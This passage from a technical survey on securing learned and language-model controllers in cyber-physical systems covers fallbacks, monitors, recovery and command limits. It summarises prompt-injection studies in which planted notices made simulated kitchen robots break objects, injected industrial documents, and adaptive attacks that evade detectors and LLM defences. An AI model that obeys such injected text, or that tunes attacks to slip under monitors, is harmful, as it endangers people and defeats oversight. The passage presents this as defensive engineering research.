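The trigger at 0.58 m assumed that the monitor reacts at once. Any delay gives the policy more time to steer the wrong way, so the designer has to move the trigger inwards. If the policy acts for d steps before the fallback takes over, the offset can grow from τ to 1.1ᵈ(τ + 1.6) − 1.6, and this must not exceed 0.8 m:

| Detection delay plus switching delay | Trigger |
|---|---|
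| None | 0.58 m |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.38 m |
| 0.2 seconds | 0.20 m |
| 0.3 seconds | 0.04 m |
| 0.4 seconds | None is safe |

The last usable row is not practical. Ordinary jitter has a standard deviation of about 7 cm, so with a trigger at 4 cm the vehicle would be outside the trigger set on more than half of all steps. Even at 0.2 seconds, jitter would cause a handover on a few steps per thousand. Errors in the monitor's position estimate also reduce this margin.

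A monitor that needs several readings to work out the plant's state adds its own delay, because its estimate is of the state when the first reading arrived. For this reason, the monitor in Al-Eryani's test failed when it used the out-of-date estimate and succeeded when it carried the estimate forward to the present.

The check must also fit into the computer's schedule. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) writes this as

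T_decision + T_assurance + T_enforcement ≤ T_control

so the time left for checking a command is whatever remains of the control period after the controller has chosen the command and the system has carried it out. Fast loops may have time for only a few simple checks. Meeting this limit does not guarantee safety, however. A monitor that finishes its calculations within every 0.1-second step may still need five steps of evidence before it raises an alarm, which is too late for the lane vehicle.

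Designers should measure these delays instead of estimating them from the speed of the software. *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes an arbiter that settles conflicts between AI agents managing a mobile network. The arbiter's calculations took negligible time, but delivering its decision to the base station took a median of 265 milliseconds. The team estimated a delay of about seven seconds for the whole loop, including a five-second agent cycle and about a second for observation.

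### Isolating, rebuilding and steering back

A handover limits the damage, but the plant may still be in a bad state with a corrupted sensor. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 papers published between 2014 and 2023 on getting a plant back to normal. It found far more research on detecting attacks than on recovering from them. Sixteen of the papers kept the normal controller and repaired the data it received, twelve used a separate recovery controller, and two dealt with supporting questions, such as which of several failed parts to repair first.

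Recovery starts with finding the corrupted channel. On a straight road, all four wheels of a car should turn at about the same speed, so one method trains a neural network to spot the wheel sensor whose readings differ from the others and gives those readings less weight. Software can also check different types of instrument against one another. A camera, a radar and a lidar can all measure the distance to the car in front, so one can substitute for another. In the best case, a controller can work out the true state as long as fewer than half of its sensors are corrupt, which matches the limit in Al-Eryani's theorem.

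If no trustworthy sensor is left for some quantity, the controller can start from an older state and use the plant's model to calculate what has happened since. To allow this, the system stores a sliding window of recent measurements and commands. It must determine when the attack began, not just when the alarm sounded, or it will start from a state the attacker had already falsified. Lu and colleagues found only one paper that tackled this problem.

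A late alarm makes this nearly useless for the lane vehicle, whose estimation errors grow at every step. Its Kalman filter normally estimates the offset to within about 5 cm. If the attack began two seconds before the alarm, the controller has to calculate 20 steps forward from the last good estimate, and the result has a standard deviation of about 45 cm, in a lane that extends 1 m to either side. With the stable version of the vehicle, whose factor is 0.9, old errors shrink at every step and the standard deviation never exceeds 5 cm.

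Once it has an estimate, a recovery controller plans a route back. One group of papers in the review treats this as an optimisation problem with a deadline T. Starting from the rebuilt state, the controller looks for the cheapest series of commands such that

- the states follow the plant's model, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t);
- every state up to the deadline is in the safe set; and
- the state at time T is in a smaller target set, such as parked on the hard shoulder.

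Later versions produced smoother movements and handled nonlinear plants. The deadline matters because the estimate gets worse while the controller runs without the corrupted sensor. For the lane vehicle, the deadline would have to fall well before the uncertainty in its estimated position is as wide as the lane.

When the plant's model is unknown, researchers have trained neural networks to estimate the missing measurements or to choose the recovery commands. Lu and colleagues point out that these methods lack the guarantees that usually come with methods based on a known model.

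Restarting the computer can remove an intruder, but the plant keeps moving during the restart. Abdi and colleagues calculated how long a plant would stay within its stable region even if an attacker gave the worst possible commands, and restarted parts of the system only during such intervals. The lane vehicle would stay recoverable for 0.4 seconds if it started from the exact centre of its lane. Few computers could restart that quickly, so its fallback would need to run on separate hardware.

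### A policy trained to fly through attacks

More recent work tries to keep the learned controller flying instead of replacing it. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) trained a drone's policy in two stages. In the first, a "teacher" network received the drone's sensor readings and information available only in a simulator: which sensor was under attack, how strongly, and for how long. It condensed these into 20 numbers describing the drone's state, and the policy learned to fly using only those numbers. In the second stage, a "student" network learned to produce the same 20 numbers from the last 200 steps of sensor data alone. The real drone would carry the student and the policy.

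The team simulated attacks on five sensors, one at a time. The drone completed between 83 and 94 per cent of its missions, depending on the sensor, and never crashed. This was only slightly better than a policy that had trained against an artificial opponent, which completed 78 to 92 per cent and also never crashed. Harder tests showed a larger difference:

| Test | ARMOR: completed / crashed | Adversarial training: completed / crashed |
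|---|---|---|
| Satellite-positioning error that grows slowly | 81% / 0% | 63% / 18% |
| Trained on positioning attacks, tested on gyroscope attacks | 60% / 0% | 0% / 60% |
| The same training, tested on gyroscope and accelerometer together | 50% / 10% | 0% / 75% |

A mission counted as complete if the drone ended within 5 m of its goal. All the tests used one simulated drone, and none of the attackers designed their signals to defeat the student network. The results suggest that a drone with this policy would need its fallback less often, but they do not show that the policy is safe enough to be the fallback, because its behaviour has no proven limits and half of the missions in the hardest test failed.

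### Protecting the monitor and fallback

All the recovery methods that Lu and colleagues reviewed assume that the recovery software works as designed. But an intruder who can rewrite the controller may also be able to rewrite the monitor. *CyFence* (Longari, Pozone and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by running the check in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the rest of the software cannot alter. This environment receives the sensor data first, stores the original control settings, checks the controller's output and decides when to switch to a backup controller. The main controller stays outside because, Longari and colleagues argue, moving it inside would make the protected part larger, harder to verify and dependent on updates that an attacker might exploit.

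They tested this design on a simulated anti-lock braking system. The check uses control theory to calculate two curves that close in on the target value over time. It raises an alarm if wheel slip goes outside these curves or if the controller misses its deadline.

Without an attack, the car travelled 62.9 m while slowing from 35 to 5 metres a second. When the attacker changed the target slip from 0.12 to 0.9, the distance rose to 90.7 m. With the check, the system switched to the backup after 0.18 seconds and the distance was 63.9 m. Changing the target only slightly, to 0.1, took 0.88 seconds to detect, but it would have added less than a metre to the distance anyway. On a real microcontroller with a control period of 5,000 microseconds, the check took 27 microseconds with a table of stored values and 502 without one.

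The longer detection time was harmless for the brakes but would be far too long for the lane vehicle. The curves also require a linear controller with known properties, so a designer using a neural policy would have to check something else, such as whether the next state is recoverable. The design also assumes that the sensor data arriving over the car's network are correct. If an attacker falsifies those data, the protected check will still run correctly, but on false information.

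### Readmitting the learned controller

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stayed in control permanently. Phan and colleagues proposed two rules for switching back. Under the first, the monitor simulates the plant with the learned controller for several steps and returns control only if no new handover would occur. Under the second, simpler rule, the monitor waits until the plant is some distance inside the trigger boundary. Both are stricter than checking that the reason for the handover has gone. If the lane vehicle's monitor returned control as soon as the offset fell below 0.58 m, a bad policy could push the vehicle straight back out, and the two controllers would keep alternating.

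A minimum waiting time also prevents this. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, the arbiter must keep each decision for at least eight seconds, one second longer than the loop's estimated delay, so that it observes the effect of one decision before making another.

While the fallback is in control, Phan and colleagues let the network keep proposing commands, simulate what each would have done, and penalise the network for any that would have been unrecoverable. They compared this with a common alternative, in which the network is given only the safe command that replaced its own. On a pendulum task with 1,000 starting positions, networks trained with penalties never gave an unrecoverable command, but those trained the alternative way gave one in every run, apparently because they had no feedback on their mistakes from which to learn to avoid them.

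None of these rules tests whether an attack is still going on. If a sensor is still corrupt, a simulation that starts from its readings may wrongly predict that the learned controller is safe, and retraining on those readings would poison the network. After an attack, the designer should also require that the corrupted channel has been isolated or repaired, that the software matches a trusted copy, and that retraining uses only data from before the attack or from trusted channels.

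### When the fallback makes things worse

A fallback that reads the same corrupted sensor as the policy gives no protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for learned perception. Its car has a neural network for driving and a simpler, verifiable lidar program that brakes for obstacles the network misses. The safety guarantee fails if the lidar program takes information from any learned part that also feeds the network's obstacle detector, because one fault can then blind both. The lidar program may still use a learned part that is independent of the obstacle detector, such as the one that finds lane markings.

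That rule covers faults in the software, and Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors never fail. An attacker could break this assumption, because the network's lane and obstacle outputs both depend on the same camera and lidar data.

Comparing reports from several AI agents does not help if all of them read the same falsified data. In one of Al-Eryani's simulations, a monitor scored five agents by how well their reports agreed. The lowest score was still 0.48 out of 1 when the network left its safe set, because every agent had drawn the correct conclusion from false readings. When one agent was simply wrong, its score fell to 0.02.

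Needless handovers are also a problem, because a driver or operator who keeps experiencing false stops may eventually turn the system off. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the driving network failed to detect an obstacle in the car's lane, and the car crashed in all ten runs. With the older safety program added, it stopped in time in every run. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the older program still braked, and the car finished its route in only one run out of ten. A version that used lane positions could ease off the accelerator instead of braking, and the car finished seven times. In a separate test, the safety program alerted the driving software to the obstacle early enough for it to plan a way round, and 29 of 39 runs finished.

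Another way to reduce needless handovers is to prove that the fallback can recover from more states. Simplex designs often hand over too early because engineers have certified only some of the states from which the fallback can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) calculates a less conservative region for each of several fallbacks and chooses between them while a mobile robot is moving. The robot stayed safe when the team injected faults, even with a learned controller trained only to imitate examples of driving.

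Choosing between fallbacks could also help where stopping is dangerous. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s, 20 m apart, and the one in front brakes to a halt. If the driver behind takes one second to react, they travel 25 m before starting to brake, so the cars collide if both brake equally hard. The proof for Bansal and colleagues' car covers only stationary obstacles ahead, not traffic behind. A drone cannot safely switch off its motors in flight either. Since an attacker may be able to force a handover, the designer has to assume it will happen at the worst moment, such as in a tunnel or in front of a lorry.

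Pulling over to the hard shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but the fallback then has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty. Both tasks require perception, which engineers could not verify. One compromise is to store a safe stopping place for each stretch of road in advance and let the policy drive only where the fallback can reach one using trusted sensors.

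## Language models that plan or advise inside a control loop

Language models can be used at several points in a physical system. A model can choose a set point, the target value that an ordinary controller then holds. The lane vehicle's planner does this when it reads roadworks notices and picks a position in the lane. A model can also break an instruction such as "put the food in the fridge" into steps for a robot, or advise an operator who decides what to do. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands.

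The measured evidence from 2026 comes from experiments on language-model planners, in a simulated kitchen and on recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, and on VLAs, in a simulator and on a robot arm. It is much less clear how many working plants and vehicles let such a model act without a person's approval. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* says that developers are rapidly integrating language models into robots, cars and industrial control, but the market forecast it cites covers all robots, not only those that use language models. In December 2025 the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which warns operators of critical infrastructure about drifting process models and ways of bypassing safety procedures. The guidance shows that the agencies expect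 operators to install AI, but not that language models already run plants.

### What the classical steps lose

Robust design worked for the lane vehicle because engineers could bound the camera's error at g metres and calculate the consequences. Text has no comparable measure of error, because adding "not" to a roadworks notice barely changes the wording but reverses the meaning. A designer therefore cannot limit the model's output by limiting the size of a change to its input. The designer also cannot compute a residual, because no physical law predicts which plan the model should produce.

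With a language model in the loop, the state also includes the conversation so far and any notes the model has stored, and no equation of motion describes how these change. A false sentence in the model's memory can have no effect for a week and then change a plan, whereas a false offset in the lane example grows by a tenth each step.

Many of these models also choose their outputs partly at random. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to pick up something to go in a blender. It chose a banana in 26 of 50 runs and a metal fork in the other 24, so the team could have learned very little from a single successful test. Even after 3,000 independent runs without a mistake, a model's true failure rate could be as high as one in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. Those runs would cover only one combination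 of instruction, scene and memory.

The planner is also slow. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model and its checking software needed 1.5 to 2.5 seconds to decide what to do about a water tank. A car at 25 m/s travels roughly 40 to 60 m in that time, so a target chosen for one stretch of road may arrive after the car has passed it. *Physical AI*, a robotics survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, notes that a robot and its surroundings also keep moving during the computation. Most designs therefore leave fast corrections to an ordinary controller and let the language model change only that controller's target.

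### From a false notice to a faithful command

Suppose the lane vehicle's planner sends a target t, and the controller applies

u(k) = −0.6y(k) + 0.5t

so that the vehicle's distance from the target halves at each step. Somebody publishes a false notice that workers have closed the left side of the lane. The language model reads it and changes the goal from keeping to the centre to passing on the right. Its plan, to move 0.9 m to the right, is a sensible response to the notice. The controller carries out the plan accurately, and after half a second the vehicle is on average 3 cm from its new target. Ordinary jitter then takes it out of the lane on about 9 per cent of steps.

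The residual and the alarm rate stay the same, as with the excessive steering gain. A check that compares the command with the control law finds no difference, because the command is correct for a target of 0.9 m. The camera, the controller and the steering all work as designed.

### What attacks have achieved

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) followed attacks of this kind through to the executed action. They used LLaMAR, a published system in which language-model modules plan subtasks, choose each robot's next action and judge whether it has finished. The robots did jobs in a simulated kitchen, such as moving food to the fridge. The attacker knew the surroundings and the robots' names but not the system's internal instructions, and could add text either to the task or to a robot's observations, as if the robot had read a printed notice. The attacker's goal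 was either to break two objects or to complete a four-step sequence that left a knife in a closed microwave. A separate program scored the results from the simulator's true state.

In 54 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot carried out at least part of the attacker's goal. In ten of those it also finished its own task, so a monitor that checked only for completion would have missed the attack. The robot resisted the attack and finished its task in six runs. In the other 20 it achieved neither goal, although the attack may not have caused all of these failures, because the robot failed 30 per cent of the time when it was not attacked.

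The software between the language model and the robot gave almost no protection. On average, the share of harmful actions that the robot completed was only two percentage points below the share it attempted. The complexity of the goal mattered more. With false text in the observations, the robot completed an average of 63 per cent of the two-step goal but only 15 per cent of the four-step one. With the text in the task instruction, it completed between 35 and 60 per cent of the four steps, because the planning module read the instruction but not the observations. Protecting the instruction channel would therefore have made long attacks harder, though an attacker may need only one action to do damage.

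In one task, the attack was an instruction to break a mug that the robot needed. The robot broke the mug in 19 of 20 runs, always before using it, and then could not finish the task. In a slicing task, the simulator let the robot slice an egg it had already broken. The robot's average score under one attack reached 90 per cent, but in a real kitchen it could have been at most 75 per cent. A simulator can therefore understate the damage from an attack.

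The attack also spread from the first robot to the second. The second robot took part in all five runs when only the first robot's observations contained the false notice, but the first never took part when the notice was only in the second's observations. The system chose both robots' actions in a single call to the language model, which processed the first robot's observations before the second's. Giving each robot a separate call reduced the attack's success but did not eliminate it, and the robots still shared a memory and a list of subtasks. Robots that share a planner can be compromised together, as can two cameras that share an encoder.

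These rates are rough, since five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 55 per cent. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text directly instead of capturing it through a camera, and the system had no filters. They also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how often stronger models would follow a false notice.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) has a larger sample but no physical control loop. Instructions planted in industrial documents succeeded in 65.1 per cent of 3,000 trials. Success depended more on the attacker's goal than on the industrial task. For predictive maintenance, attacks meant to falsify the output succeeded 97 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for attacks meant to suppress information. If the output of an agent that orders engine maintenance, like the one ConfGuard protects, were falsified,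 the agent could order an unnecessary repair or miss a necessary one.

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* describes further attacks on the models that control robots. In one attack, altered images made a VLA output "stop", which left the robot unable to act. The paper also describes a study which found that a model could refuse a dangerous request in words while still generating code to carry it out. A filter on the model's written answers would miss this second failure, so the designer has to check the model's commands.

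### Is the gap between language and physics a new problem?

In that survey, Ma, Guo and colleagues argue that many failures come from a mismatch between reasoning in language and its physical consequences, rather than from faults in the language model or classical control faults. For example, a robot told to grasp a fragile glass quickly can identify the right glass and make a logical plan, but the glass will slip if the required acceleration is more than friction can support.

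The survey attributes this to each layer pursuing a different objective. The language model picks the goal that best fits the instruction, the motion planner finds an efficient path to that goal, and the controller follows the path. Each layer also passes on less information than it received. The planner may get "pick up the glass" without the warning that it is fragile, and the controller gets a path without the reason for moving slowly. A safety filter can then carry out a dangerous goal without violating any of its constraints, which the survey calls "formally safe execution of unsafe intent".

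A security engineer could reply that existing methods are enough if designers apply them at every interface. Nagaraja and colleagues' attack exploited a familiar weakness, since the system put untrusted text into the same input as its instructions. Separating the two would help, as would withholding commands that the job does not require, such as a command for breaking things when the robot's job is to move food to a fridge.

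Control engineering already covers part of what the survey presents as new. The survey stresses that the same action can be safe in one state and dangerous in another, which is why the lane vehicle has a recoverable set. It also stresses that small errors grow around the loop, and a stability calculation measures this growth. Contrary to the survey, safe layers can add up to a safe system if engineers write the layers' limits in the same physical variable. If the planner can only set targets within 0.5 m of the centre, the vehicle has 0.5 m left for jitter. That is nearly seven standard deviations, so the vehicle almost never leaves its lane.

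But suppose a road worker is standing at the right-hand edge. A false notice could move the vehicle 0.5 m to the right, which is within the permitted range and keeps the vehicle in its lane, yet the vehicle may hit the worker. The interface carries only a number, so no check on that number can reveal that the reason for it was false. A rule to keep clear of people would require perception, which is another learned component.

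The survey is therefore right about hazards that depend on meaning or context, but less convincing about hazards that engineers can express as a distance, speed or force. Its examples, which come from other studies, show that such mismatches happen but not what share of failures they cause. Its proposed remedy, constraints that hold across every layer, is closer to the interface view than its argument suggests.

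### Limiting commands and simulating plans

A typed command has a fixed set of fields, each with a permitted kind of value, so the model cannot send free text to the plant. In Gopali and colleagues' system, the main fields are a drain rate and a duration. The model may lower the tank's water level by at most 60 mm per time step, for 5 to 50 steps, and may not add water.

A forecasting network called TimesFM predicts the tank's level over the next 24 steps. If the predicted peak reaches 1,000 mm, the language model proposes three ways to drain the tank. The software then changes the forecast ŷ to show the effect of each plan:

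ŷ′(t) = ŷ(t) + μ × min(t + 1, δ)

Here μ is the drain rate, written as a negative number, and δ is the duration. If the original forecast for t = 4 is 1,050 mm and the plan drains 20 mm a step for at least five steps, the new forecast is 950 mm. The software chooses the plan with the lowest peak, or does nothing if no plan lowers the peak.

The team ran 15 trials on recorded data with artificial disturbances, and repeated them with two other kinds of forecasting network:

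| Forecasting network | Trials with a predicted breach | Breaches averted in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 8 | 5 |
| LSTM | 4 | 4 |
| TCN | 6 | 2 |

In the paper's main result, its system prevented five breaches in 15 trials, while the alternatives prevented four and two. But the LSTM version averted every breach it predicted, and the plans were judged using each network's own forecasts. Nobody carried out the plans on a plant, so the comparison cannot show which network would best protect a real tank.

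The rule that μ must be negative is the simplest part of the design and may be the most useful. Gopali and colleagues say that the language model sometimes proposed adding water to an overfull tank, and they credit the simulation with blocking this, but the rule would have rejected those plans before any simulation. The system executed no invalid command in the 15 trials.

The simulation checks only the highest predicted level, and its formula assumes that the valve will drain exactly as much as the plan says. A plan to drain at the maximum rate for 24 steps would remove 1,440 mm of water from a tank that holds about 1,000 mm, but the published rules set no minimum level that would rule it out.

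The simulation also relies on the sensor's reading. Two of the five averted breaches came in trials that the paper describes as sensor bias or sensor corruption. If the gauge is wrong and the real level is normal, draining the tank is a mistake and may be what an attacker wants. A designer who uses plan simulation needs upper and lower limits, a plant model that engineers have tested separately, and a starting state from a trusted channel. Gopali and colleagues propose replacing the formula with a calibrated simulator.

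### Checking each action independently

A simulation can be wrong, so something should also check each command just before it reaches the actuators. Runtime assurance can do this if its monitor takes the plant's state from trusted sensors and not just from the agents' messages.

The command limits have to leave room for ordinary jitter below the monitor's threshold. Suppose the lane vehicle's monitor switches to the fallback at 0.58 m, as in the earlier example. A target of 0.5 m leaves only 8 cm for jitter, so the vehicle would exceed the threshold on more than one step in ten. Limiting targets to 0.3 m leaves a margin of almost four standard deviations of the jitter. The gate that enforces this limit should also reject old targets, since the planner may have calculated them for a different stretch of road.

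Buurmeijer and colleagues' results support enforcing physical limits outside the model. In simulation, they required a robot to lift objects by no more than 10 cm in one test and by at least 20 cm in another. Putting the requirement in the instruction barely changed the robot's behaviour. Generating 100 candidate movements and choosing the best met the requirement in fewer than 10 per cent of runs and raised the median computing time by 583 per cent. Clipping the motion command worked well, although the lower limit needed a 4 cm margin.

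Clipping cannot stop the robot from choosing a metal fork for the blender, because the fork and the banana can require nearly the same movement. The designer could remove the fork, add a separate object detector, or change the model's internal computation.

### Treating the model itself as a plant

In November 2026, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, proposed treating generative models as dynamical systems that engineers can steer with feedback. They describe a model as four processes, one inside another:

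| Process | State | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a sequence | Information carried forward from earlier tokens (pieces of text or other data) | The next token |
| Passing through the network | Activations, the network's internal numbers | The next layer |
| Generating an output | The output so far | Another token or refinement |
| Interacting with the world | The conversation and other context | The next exchange |

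The second process has the most relevant evidence for robots. Engineers collect labelled examples and fit a linear sensor, ζ = W·h + b, which estimates some feature of the robot's behaviour from the activations h. If the reading exceeds a chosen maximum, the controller adds the smallest correction that brings it back:

(ζ_max − ζ) W / ‖W‖²

For instance, if W = (3, 4), the reading is 7 and the maximum is 2, then the correction is (−0.6, −0.8). This changes the reading by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5. When the reading is within its limits, the controller does nothing.

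Buurmeijer and colleagues tried this on a robot arm, with 50 runs for each task and method. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot made the preferred choice:

| Preferred choice | Unmodified model | Changed instruction | Internal controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana, not metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Glass, not plastic, bowl for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |
| Coffee mug's handle, not its rim | 14% | 46% | 74% |

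The controller added only about 1 per cent to the computing time. The results are promising for a type of hazard that command limits do not cover, but even with 50 successes in 50 runs, the true failure rate could still be 5.8 per cent. As Buurmeijer and colleagues acknowledge, the mathematics guarantees that the internal reading stays within its limits, not that the robot behaves safely. The designer also has to know the hazard in advance to collect labelled examples. The experiments did not include an attacker, who might find a picture that changes the robot's choice without changing the reading.

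*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) connects the model's output to the plant. It writes the physical state x as

dx/dt = f₀(x) + f₁(x)u₁ + … + f_m(x)u_m

where f₀ describes how the plant moves by itself, the inputs u₁ to u_m are the model's motor commands, and each other f describes the effect of one command. Engineers can then define the feature they want to control as a function of the physical state, such as the height of the gripper.

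The conversation is harder to model. Amo Alonso and Pavone write its next state as a function of the present context, the model's action and whatever a user or supervising system adds, but nobody has an equation for that function. *GenCtrl* (2026) instead samples many conversations to estimate which outputs a user can steer a model towards. In one test, users had five turns to control the formality of a small language model's text, and they could reliably reach barely half the range. The paper describes controllability as fragile and says it can't be taken for granted.

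Sampling can also miss rare outputs that an attacker would look for. Suppose engineers sort the outputs into ten groups and want 95 per cent confidence of seeing every group that occurs at least 5 per cent of the time. The formula gives 104 runs. An output that occurs once in a thousand runs has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in any of them, but an attacker can search for a conversation that makes it likely.

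All the results in Amo Alonso and Pavone's article come from earlier papers, and each controller worked on only one of the four processes. Correcting one process changes the conditions for the others, and combining the controllers remains future work. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe the framework as "far from being a finished theory". They also treat control through the conversation as a last line of defence, because the model has already produced its action before anyone can respond, and if that action was a motor command, the robot may already be moving.

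## Attacking the defended system again and deciding when to stop

A defence changes the control loop, so it may also change which attack is worst. For example, the Mahalanobis detector for engine maintenance did far worse once the attacker tuned the attack to it. Retraining causes a similar problem because it produces a new component that engineers have not tested.

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) credits Tramèr and colleagues with establishing that designers must test defences against such attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes two language-model defences that let through as few as 1 per cent of fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones.

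Industrial detectors have the same weakness. *Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural-network detectors on a liquid-mixing plant built from commercial equipment. The detectors caught 84 to 99 per cent of random attacks. They caught about 70 per cent when the attacker had no inside knowledge but had trained to evade detection, and less than 0.3 per cent when the attacker knew everything about the detectors.

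### One turn of the design loop

A designer can organise each turn in five steps:

1. Fix the measure of harm in physical terms, and keep it the same on every turn.
2. Find the worst attack on the current design, using only the access that the inventory allows.
3. Change one thing, so that any improvement or new weakness has a known cause.
4. Search again with an attacker who knows about the change, and rerun the old attacks as well.
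5. Record the attacks that still work, the access each one needs, and every assumption behind the result.

The harm measure determines which attacks the designer will notice. Pasikhani and colleagues' attacker aimed to wear out equipment and spoil the product. In the setting they chose for their main experiments, the attack cut throughput by 4.1 per cent and made the equipment cycle 7.9 per cent more often. A designer who counted only departures from the safe set might have recorded no harm.

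The second step needs people who did not build the defence. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which one team defended a drone swarm guarding a base and another planned attacks on it. Both used STPA-Sec, a method that starts from the losses to prevent and works back to the commands that could cause them. The attackers proposed 21 attacks without inside knowledge of the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. In one, the attackers created ambiguous signals that the drones automatically went to investigate, leaving the real intruders unobserved. The drones were working as designed, so testing the vision model alone would not have revealed the problem.

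### Two turns on the lane vehicle

The lane vehicle begins with one position sensor, its camera network. In the worst attack so far, a false offset starts at 1 cm, grows by 10% each step and takes the vehicle out of its lane at step 49. An attack counts as harmful if the true offset exceeds 1 m before the vehicle has responded to an alarm.

On the first turn, the designer adds a position sensor that the attacker cannot reach. Its error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, twice the camera's, so the vehicle keeps steering by the camera and uses the new sensor only as a check. The difference between the two readings has a standard deviation of √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.224 m. An alarm set at three standard deviations sounds when the readings differ by more than 0.67 m.

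The false offset now shows up in the difference between the readings, because it affects only one of them. It reaches 0.66 m at step 44 and 0.73 m at step 45, four steps before the vehicle leaves its lane. Noise will usually set off the alarm earlier, and the chance that it still has not sounded after step 45 is about 3 per cent. Starting with a smaller false offset does not help the attacker, since it delays the alarm and the departure equally.

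An attacker who knows about the alarm would raise the false offset to 0.67 m and hold it there. This would keep the vehicle 0.80 m off centre on average, and ordinary jitter would take it out of the lane on about four steps in a thousand. The calculation favours the attacker, because noise would set off the alarm on about half the steps at that offset.

On the second turn, the designer averages the last four differences. This halves the standard deviation, so the threshold falls to 0.34 m at the same false-alarm rate. The average lags slightly behind a growing error and reaches the threshold at step 39, which leaves ten steps. An attacker who holds the false offset at the new threshold gets a steady offset of only 0.40 m.

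| Design | Growing error reaches the threshold | Steps left | Steady offset at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Never | None | No limit |
| Second sensor, single readings | Step 45 | 4 | 0.80 m |
| Second sensor, average of four | Step 39 | 10 | 0.40 m |

But averaging creates a new weakness. Camera errors of +1.4, +1.4, −1.4 and −1.4 m, repeated in that order, cancel out over any four consecutive readings. If the attacker builds the pattern up gradually, the averaged alarm stays quiet while the vehicle swings about 1 m to each side. The single-reading alarm would catch this, so the designer has to keep both alarms. Ignoring noise, camera errors that stay within both thresholds can then move the vehicle at most 0.70 m.

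After the first turn, the system needs a position sensor outside the attacker's reach, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 m, and must respond within 0.4 seconds of the alarm. The second turn extends the response limit to one second, but requires both alarms and errors that are independent from one step to the next. The fallback described earlier can recover only from offsets up to 0.8 m, so using it reduces the limits to zero for the first turn and 0.6 seconds for the second.

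These figures assume that the noise is normal, the factor of 1.1 is exact and the second sensor has no constant error. If the second sensor always read 0.1 m too far to one side, the attacker could raise the steady offset from 0.40 to 0.52 m. The calculation also covers only attackers who avoid the alarms. A single camera error of 1.7 m would move the vehicle 1.02 m in one step, before any alarm could help. The designer should record this attack as unsolved, and in the next turn could add the earlier rule that keeps the position used for steering close to the trusted reading.

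### Measures for comparing designs

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a review from October 2025, covers measures for comparing designs that are too large to analyse by hand. One measure, the security index of a sensor or actuator, is the smallest number of channels an attacker must alter to carry out an attack that includes that component and leaves every measurement as it would have been without the attack. A component with a low index is easy to attack unnoticed. In a benchmark power network with five generators, the index ranged from 2 to 6.

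The original lane vehicle's camera has an index of 2, because a perfectly hidden attack also requires control of the steering. Adding a second sensor that the attacker can reach raises the index to 3. If the attacker cannot reach the second sensor, no perfectly hidden attack exists and the index is infinite. But the growing false offset needs only the camera. The index excludes this attack because its first centimetre makes it very hard to detect rather than perfectly undetectable. The index can change drastically when the plant's parameters change, for example when part of a power grid disconnects. Calculating the index exactly is impractical for large systems, but an upper bound is quick to calculate.

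A second measure is the worst impact of a stealthy attack, which Urbina and colleagues used to compare detectors. The review writes it as:

I = the largest J(a) such that f(r) ≤ τ

Here a is the attack, J the physical harm, r the residual, f the detector's score and τ its threshold. For steady camera errors, the first turn reduced I from infinity to 0.80 m, and the second reduced it to 0.40 m. When I is infinite, designers can compare the time until harm instead.

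Risk measures allow for uncertainty about the plant. Suppose the lane vehicle's factor depends on its load, and the attacker holds the false offset at 0.34 m:

| Factor | Probability | Steady offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 70% | 0.40 m |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.50 m |
| 1.3 | 5% | 0.67 m |
| 1.4 | 5% | 1.01 m |

The expected offset is 0.47 m. The value at risk at the 95 per cent level is 0.67 m, so the offset is no larger than this with 95 per cent probability. The conditional value at risk, the average of the offsets of 0.67 m or more, is 0.84 m. The worst case is 1.01 m, which occurs under the heaviest load and takes the vehicle out of its lane. A designer who reported only one of the first three figures would miss this.

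### Replacing the plant model

All three measures normally require a plant model. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) shows how to calculate the index from recordings instead. Like data-enabled predictive control, the method builds possible runs of the plant from weighted sums of recorded windows, here 2L steps long. It searches for a chain of such sums that could be a hidden attack. The chain must begin with zeros, keep every protected sensor at zero, and agree from one window to the next. The index of component i is the smallest number of unprotected channels that such a chain can use while including i.

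They proved that this equals the model-based index if L is at least the number of states n and the input is persistently exciting of order n + 2L. For the lane vehicle, that takes at least five steps of data. The proof assumes a linear plant without noise, so it doesn't apply to a neural network that takes images as input. The recordings must also be free of poisoning.

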